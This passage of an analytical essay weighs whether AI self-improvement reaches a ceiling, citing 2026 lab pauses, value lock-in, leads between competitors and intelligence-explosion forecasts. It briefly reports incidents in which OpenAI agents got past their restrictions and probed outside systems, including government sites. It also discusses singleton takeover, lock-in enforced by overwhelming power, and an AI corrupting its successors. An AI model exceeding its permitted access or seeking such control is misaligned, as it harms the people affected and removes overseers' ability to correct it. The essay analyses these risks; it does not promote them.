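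The line is harder to reconcile with METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has nearly doubled in speed. Between August 2025 and September 2026, the best public score rose from 150 to 167, or about 16 points a year. The two may differ because METR also had results from unreleased models, which don't appear in a public index until later. Another possible reason is that the public record follows whichever company is in front, so a company that is catching up can improve faster than the record does. Or Anthropic's index, which uses easily checked tasks, may exaggerate the change. If the speed-up is real and other companies share it, the public line should get steeper.

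In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic also considers that the trend might stall because progress follows an S-shaped curve or energy and chips run short. The Decoder reports that the company thinks this unlikely because it has seen no flattening so far. The lack of flattening rules out a plateau that has already begun, but it is weak evidence against one that might begin in 2030, since early data can't distinguish an S-shaped curve from an exponential one.

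### The pauses of 2026

Improvement can also end because people decide to stop it. Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that a new version of the policy dropped this pledge, and that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. No work stopped or restarted as a result of the change.

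OpenAI paused some of its training after incidents in which its AI agents got past their restrictions and reached outside computer systems. In August it announced that it had suspended part of its reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful results, a decision Axios described in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). The two-week pause affected training meant to prepare the latest models for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

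The September pause was broader. After another incident, OpenAI stopped one training run, then announced that it would suspend all other training and testing of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. It set no end date. The Associated Press article *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026) reports that the company said it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

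The August pauses were delays. At 15 index points a year, two weeks of progress is about 0.6 of a point, far too little to show up in the long-term record. The September pause had no fixed length and would last until OpenAI judged that it had met the condition for ending it. In each case the company intended to continue. None of the decisions came from an AI system protecting its own goals, which is the situation Salib's argument describes.

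Others called for a slower pace but did not stop anything themselves. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published a 3,800-word essay calling for government regulation and an industry-wide slowdown. President Trump dismissed fears about the technology as "a hoax" and rejected new rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia argued that companies would pace themselves safely, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that laboratories should rely on independent evaluators.

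METR's assessment covers the weeks before and after Amodei's essay, and it describes his company as moving almost twice as fast as a year earlier. Amodei had asked the whole industry to slow down, so this isn't necessarily hypocrisy. But it shows that a call for restraint has little effect by itself when each company waits for the others.

### What a lasting halt would require

Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic would support a pause if several well-resourced laboratories at or near the frontier, in several countries, agreed to stop under the same conditions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* summarises the reasoning that if one laboratory stopped alone, the main result would be that another took the lead. The proposal is to slow development or pause it temporarily, which would mean a longer delay but would not end development.

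If two laboratories are above Burtsev's threshold for runaway growth only because they learn from each other, stopping one might bring the other back below it. But the one still running would continue to improve and might eventually cross the threshold on its own.

Each participant would also need to know that the others had stopped. Training runs use a lot of electricity and chips, which others can detect, but small experiments and new ideas are much easier to hide. Inspectors would need access to the kind of evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment, which rivals would also want to see. Chen and colleagues say the most neglected area in the field is measuring self-improvement well enough for governance. Anthropic's plan to give outside evaluators the same access as employees could help if the evaluators can publish enough for others to trust their findings.

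The agreement would have to cover chip production as well as training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's total AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. Suppose all laboratories stopped training for a year while factories kept making enough chips to sustain that growth. When training resumed, a run using the same share of the larger stock would have 3.3 times the computing power, which would add nearly 8 points on Epoch's index. A single generation of models would then recover about half of the progress forgone during the pause.

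People outside the laboratories can restrict this input without agreement among AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026. Such cancellations could slow AI development considerably, but a company that can't build in one place may build in another. A lasting halt would require limits on chips or data centres across countries, and governments would have to keep renewing those limits as better algorithms made the remaining hardware more powerful.

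## What each picture implies for the course of advanced AI

Unless people agree to halt it, self-improvement could bring every system to the same ceiling, stop at different levels in different systems, or continue with no foreseeable end. Who ends up with power, and for how long, depends partly on which of these happens.

### Technological maturity

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a civilisation's technological maturity as a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest that anyone could ever achieve. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), he conjectures that a civilisation will gain every important basic capability that any possible technology could provide, unless research effectively ceases.

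The conjecture sets no date, so it would hold even if useful inventions came once a century. It also assumes that continued research eventually succeeds, which isn't guaranteed, since a program can search forever at a fixed point. Bostrom's claim is easier to defend because it refers to capabilities rather than particular designs. To gain the capability of flight, for example, a civilisation only has to find one of the many ways to build a flying machine.

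A mature civilisation's capabilities would be nearly final, but it could still prove new theorems or change its goals. Its members would compete for resources rather than better technology. If everyone has the best possible computers, the only way to have twice as much computing power as a rival is to have twice as much matter and energy. Falling behind in territory could be harder to reverse than falling behind in technology, because others may already have taken what is left. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists a race for resources beyond Earth among the challenges of rapid AI progress.

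### Does a common program mean a single ruler?

Yampolskiy argues that if self-improving systems converge on one program, as his theory holds, the result is what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-making agent in control of everything. He adds that copies of the program in distant parts of the universe could cooperate without communicating, since each could predict the others by simulating them.

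Systems that run the same code don't necessarily cooperate or act as one agent. If the best possible chess program plays against a copy of itself, one can win only if the other loses, so they gain nothing by cooperating even if they can predict each other's play. The same applies to any goal that refers to the system itself, such as that of Salib's AI, which wants to bend as much metal as possible itself. Identical agents may cooperate when both would gain, as the embedded agents of Meulemans and colleagues do, but cooperating doesn't make them one agent. To predict a distant copy, a system would also need to know what that copy has observed, which the code doesn't contain.

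A singleton could also arise without convergence. Bostrom's term covers a world government as well as a machine, so a singleton could rule over thousands of different programs. A developer might become a singleton by getting far enough ahead of everyone else, whether or not its rivals would eventually have built the same system.

Yampolskiy also speculates that humanity is slowly moving towards the same final program, and that people could study it to learn their own purpose and their "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what they would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. But people could not learn which goal to choose from a program that is equally good at pursuing any goal.

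### How long values could last

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), an essay on the website of the research organisation Forethought, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI would make it feasible to preserve a set of values, and pursue them competently, for millions of years and plausibly for trillions. Regimes in the past have lost their original aims because leaders died, successors disagreed, and later generations read the founding documents differently. The essay explains how AI could prevent each of these:

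1. An institution stores a detailed record of its values in many digital copies and regularly corrects any errors.
2. It also stores AI systems that understood the values at the start. When a new situation arises, it can run one of them and ask how the values apply.
3. AI systems do the institution's work. It checks them against the stored originals and replaces any that have drifted.
4. The institution has enough power to defeat any rebellion or outside attack.

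The first step is the easiest to defend. Suppose an institution keeps 101 copies of every bit, each copy has a 1 per cent chance of flipping in a year, and once a year a majority vote restores the ones that changed. The vote gets a bit wrong only if at least 51 of its copies flip in the same year, which has a probability of about 10^(−73). Even a record of a trillion bits would almost certainly survive a trillion years unchanged. The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, so it doesn't cover a war or a design fault that affects all of them at once.

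The most demanding condition is having enough power to defeat every rival, and error correction does not help an institution gain it. *AGI and Lock-in* argues only that lock-in would be feasible if an institution had such power. Holden Karnofsky had earlier suggested that advanced AI could lead to societies that remain stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, on his blog Cold Takes, he named this idea as a weak point of his essay series and called his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* supplies much of the missing detail about how an institution could preserve its values, but whether any group will become dominant enough is still a matter of judgement.

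A common ceiling would make lock-in easier in two ways. First, it would limit the number of rewrites, each of which could change a system's goals. If each rewrite carries a 1 per cent risk and the system reaches its final program after 60 of them, there is a 55 per cent chance that its goals have survived, and no later rewrite can endanger them. If rewriting never ends, the goals last only if the risk per rewrite falls quickly enough. Second, the ceiling would protect the institution from surprises, because once there are no important technologies left to discover, no rebel can invent a weapon that the institution has never considered. While discoveries continue, the institution would have to control research as well as armies, or stop research altogether.

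### When systems stop at different levels

Self-improving systems might also stop at different levels, even if none is near a fundamental limit. Yampolskiy expects stopping points below the human level and thinks there are probably some above it, but that one at exactly the human level would be rare. He also doubts that a system can always improve without getting worse for a while, since it may have to go through worse designs to reach a better one.

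Suppose there are nine possible designs in a row, with scores of 2, 4, 5, 3, 1, 4, 7, 9 and 8. A system can change only into a design next to its own, and it moves to the best one available if that raises its score. A system that starts with any of the first four designs stops at a score of 5, and all the others stop at 9. A system that starts with the fifth design, which has the lowest score, therefore finishes ahead of one that starts with the second, which scores four times as high. Someone who tested the systems at the start would learn little about where they would finish.

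The search method also matters. If the system at 5 could consider designs up to four places away, it would find the one that scores 7 and then the one that scores 9. The Darwin Gödel Machine showed the same effect in practice when it stalled without its archive.

In this future, decisions that developers make early, and perhaps casually, about the system's basic architecture, its training data and how widely it searches for changes could have lasting effects. The system's goals could have lasting effects whichever future comes about. Ord warns that a single AI with the wrong goals could deliberately corrupt all its successors. A common ceiling would not correct this, because it would make the systems equally capable without giving them the same aims.

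If systems stop improving at different levels, some developers would stay permanently ahead only if the others couldn't learn from them. A system stuck at level 5 can't find the best design on its own, but it can copy that design if its developers see it published or steal it. Unequal levels are most likely to last where developers work in secret or where the better design needs hardware that others can't obtain.

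### Why endless growth is hard to predict

If growth has no end, nobody can describe a final state to plan for, and Karl Popper's argument about prediction becomes especially relevant. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, he used it against the idea that history follows laws that scholars could discover and use to foresee the future. In outline, it runs:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
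2. No scientific method can predict how our knowledge will grow.
3. So no scientific method can predict the future course of history.

Step 2 depends on the point that a predictor can't know today what it will discover only tomorrow. Popper extended this to societies of predictors that work together.

The argument allows one predictor to foresee what a less advanced one will learn. A chemistry teacher can often tell what a class will find in an experiment, and a very advanced AI might know what human scientists were about to discover. But no one could do this for the most advanced system. If improvement never ends, there will always be a system whose discoveries nobody can foresee, although which system that is will keep changing.

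Popper accepted that some social predictions are possible. Trends in quantities are often easier to foresee than the content of discoveries. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore predicted how many components would fit on a chip ten years later without knowing how engineers would achieve it. Similarly, someone might correctly forecast how fast AI will improve without knowing what it will invent.

A ceiling would make some facts about the distant future easier to predict than the path towards it. For example, researchers have proved that a game of checkers between two perfect players ends in a draw, so we can predict that result without knowing how a future checkers program will work. Lloyd's limits on computation similarly apply to computers that nobody has designed. If systems can stop at several levels, this reasoning gives only the upper limit, and forecasting where a system will stop also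 requires knowing where it started.

### One transformation or many

Genewein and colleagues think that if AI progress keeps accelerating, it makes more sense to expect a series of transformations, as AI helps produce breakthroughs in one area of science and technology after another. They think the common picture, in which human-level AI causes a single upheaval and the world then settles into a new state, could be wrong in that case. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect many challenges in quick succession, including new weapons, new ways to seize power, and questions about the rights of digital beings.

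MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining that everything discovered between 1925 and 2025 had arrived within ten years. Fewer than eight months would have separated the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. The danger is that technology would change ten times as fast while people still thought, negotiated and passed laws at their usual speed.

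AI could transform society repeatedly without growing forever. Genewein and colleagues expect growth in any finite system to slow eventually and follow an S-shaped curve, but many upheavals could happen during a long rise towards the ceiling. Some could come even after the best systems had stopped improving. Genewein and colleagues estimate that cheaper hardware and more efficient software reduce the computing cost of a fixed AI task at least fourfold each year, though they warn that their estimates could be wrong by some orders of magnitude. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $240,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. Almost anyone could then afford work that only a government or a giant company can afford now, even if AI gained no new abilities. Costs would eventually stop falling too.

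### Two developers six months apart

The shape of growth also affects the balance between competitors. Suppose two developers follow the same course, but one is six months behind. The table shows the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's t years after the leader started.

| Leader's capability | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 3.9 | Year 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises in a straight line (equals t) | 2 | 1.2 | 1.15 | 1.13 |
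| Doubles every six months | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Equals 1/(4 − t) | 1.17 | 1.5 | 6 | Model fails at year 4 |
| Equals 1/(4 − t) up to a ceiling of 100 | 1.17 | 1.5 | 6 | 1 |

With steady doubling, the follower always has half the leader's capability. With singular growth, the follower's capability is 1/(4.5 − t), and the leader is 1 + 0.5/(4 − t) times as capable. That ratio is only slightly above 1 at the start but grows without limit as year 4 approaches, even though the follower stays exactly half a year behind.

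A shared ceiling of 100 eventually brings the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's back to 1. The leader reaches the ceiling just before year 4, when it is 51 times as capable as the follower. The follower catches up about six months later, but for about the first five of those months the leader is still more than ten times as capable. A higher ceiling makes this temporary advantage larger. If the ceiling is 10,000, the ratio peaks at about 5,000.

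When growth is linear, a lead fades even though growth never ends. So whether a lead grows or shrinks depends more on the pace of growth than on whether growth ever ends. A lead that would disappear after six months can still be decisive if the leader uses it to disable its rivals or seize resources they need.

In September 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues warned in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for example in cyber warfare. Their co-authors include AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. According to a summary by GovAI, an AI governance research centre, even the prospect of such a lead could provoke an international conflict. A rival that expects to fall hopelessly behind at year 3.9 has a reason to act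 at year 3, when the gap still looks small.

The gap between real developers changes over time. The follower can narrow it by copying published ideas, stealing secrets or recruiting the leader's staff, and a leader that is six months ahead loses its whole lead if it alone pauses for six months. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate that open models are only four months behind the best closed ones, and they think the spread of technology could help preserve checks on power.

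Davidson and colleagues expect an intelligence explosion driven only by software to favour the few companies that already have the best models and the most chips. If growth also needs new chips, factories and power stations, the companies and countries that can build them have more influence. Growth also takes longer, which gives others more time to respond.

### Forecasts of how large an explosion would be

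Chan and colleagues estimate that AI progress could become ten times as fast within about 17 months of full automation, if the returns to research stayed at their estimated level and nothing else slowed progress. They start from the finding that better software alone now doubles the efficiency of training every 4.5 months. In their model, each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before, so the pace is ten times as high after about 8.5 doublings.

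The 76 per cent comes from Jones's growth equation, with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. These are averages of estimates for three areas of AI research. Jones assumed that λ, which allows for duplicated work, can't be above 1. A value of 1.40 implies that twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. If λ is 1 and β is still 1.01, the research return (λ divided by β) falls just below 1 and progress doesn't accelerate. If λ is 1 but the return keeps its estimated value of about 1.39, the tenfold increase takes about 23 months instead of 17. The forecast thus depends heavily on the return and, for a given return, only moderately on λ. For two of the three areas, the 90 per cent range for the return extends below 1.

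Other forecasts are larger. *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), suggests that automated researchers could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less, a gain of at least 100,000-fold, compared with about 360-fold for the 8.5 doublings in Chan and colleagues' calculation. MacAskill and Moorhouse project that effective training compute could grow a further ten-millionfold over a decade, or about fivefold a year. This is slower than the tenfold or more a year that they report for recent years, because they allow for limits on power and other inputs.

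Surveys of AI researchers show a wide range of views. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the median respondent gave about even odds that one argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. According to this argument, once AI does nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast in under five years. The median respondent also gave a 60 per cent chance that machines would be vastly better than people at every profession within 30 years of the arrival of human-level AI.

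Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They largely agreed that AI would develop from an assistant into an autonomous developer, but disagreed about what would happen next, and those in universities were more sceptical about explosive growth. Interviews with 25 people can't establish how common each view is, though they can help explain the disagreement.

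### What forecasts leave out about the end

None of these survey questions is about whether improvement would eventually stop. The 30-year question from AI Impacts comes closest, but a respondent could answer 60 per cent whether they expected endless growth or a ceiling far above the human level.

The best-known forecasts for the next few years can't settle whether self-improvement reaches a final state, whether or not they come true. Chan and colleagues report that, on some tentative extrapolations, AI will by mid-2028 be completing research projects that take people months. Lermen (2026) reports that Pachocki expects a fully automated research system by 2028, and that Clark gives a 60 per cent chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028. If all of these forecasts come true, they will be strong evidence that self-improvement can go a long way, but not that it can go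 on forever. If they all fail, the cause may be a temporary shortage of chips or data.

In a note, Chan and colleagues write that the research return must eventually fall below 1, because AI progress will meet computational and physical limits, and that nobody knows how much progress is possible before then. The return has to fall because, in their model, a constant return would make software infinitely efficient less than two months after progress reached ten times its present pace. But a return below 1 means only that progress slows, and slowing progress may still have no ceiling. Their paper predicts an end to acceleration but leaves open whether improvement ends.

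Davidson and colleagues estimate that software could improve by a further factor of 10^12, which is closer to a forecast of a final state. This estimate is much less certain than the forecasts for 2028, since part of it is a guess. A factor of 10^12 is about 40 doublings, and the 8.5 doublings in Chan and colleagues' calculation would be only about a fifth of that.

One proposal, from a comment on Davidson and colleagues' work, is for forecasters to predict the height of the eventual plateau, measured in effective compute, and the date it begins. Under this proposal, the plateau begins when the rate of progress falls back below its 2025 level. People could check such a forecast within a reasonable time, which is an advantage over asking about the limits of intelligence. But AI was improving quickly in 2025, so a system could reach this "plateau" and still become many times more capable. To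 distinguish a ceiling from slow endless growth, forecasters would also have to predict how the rate changes after that date. A rate that settled at half its 2025 level would point to continued growth, while one that kept halving every year would point to a ceiling.
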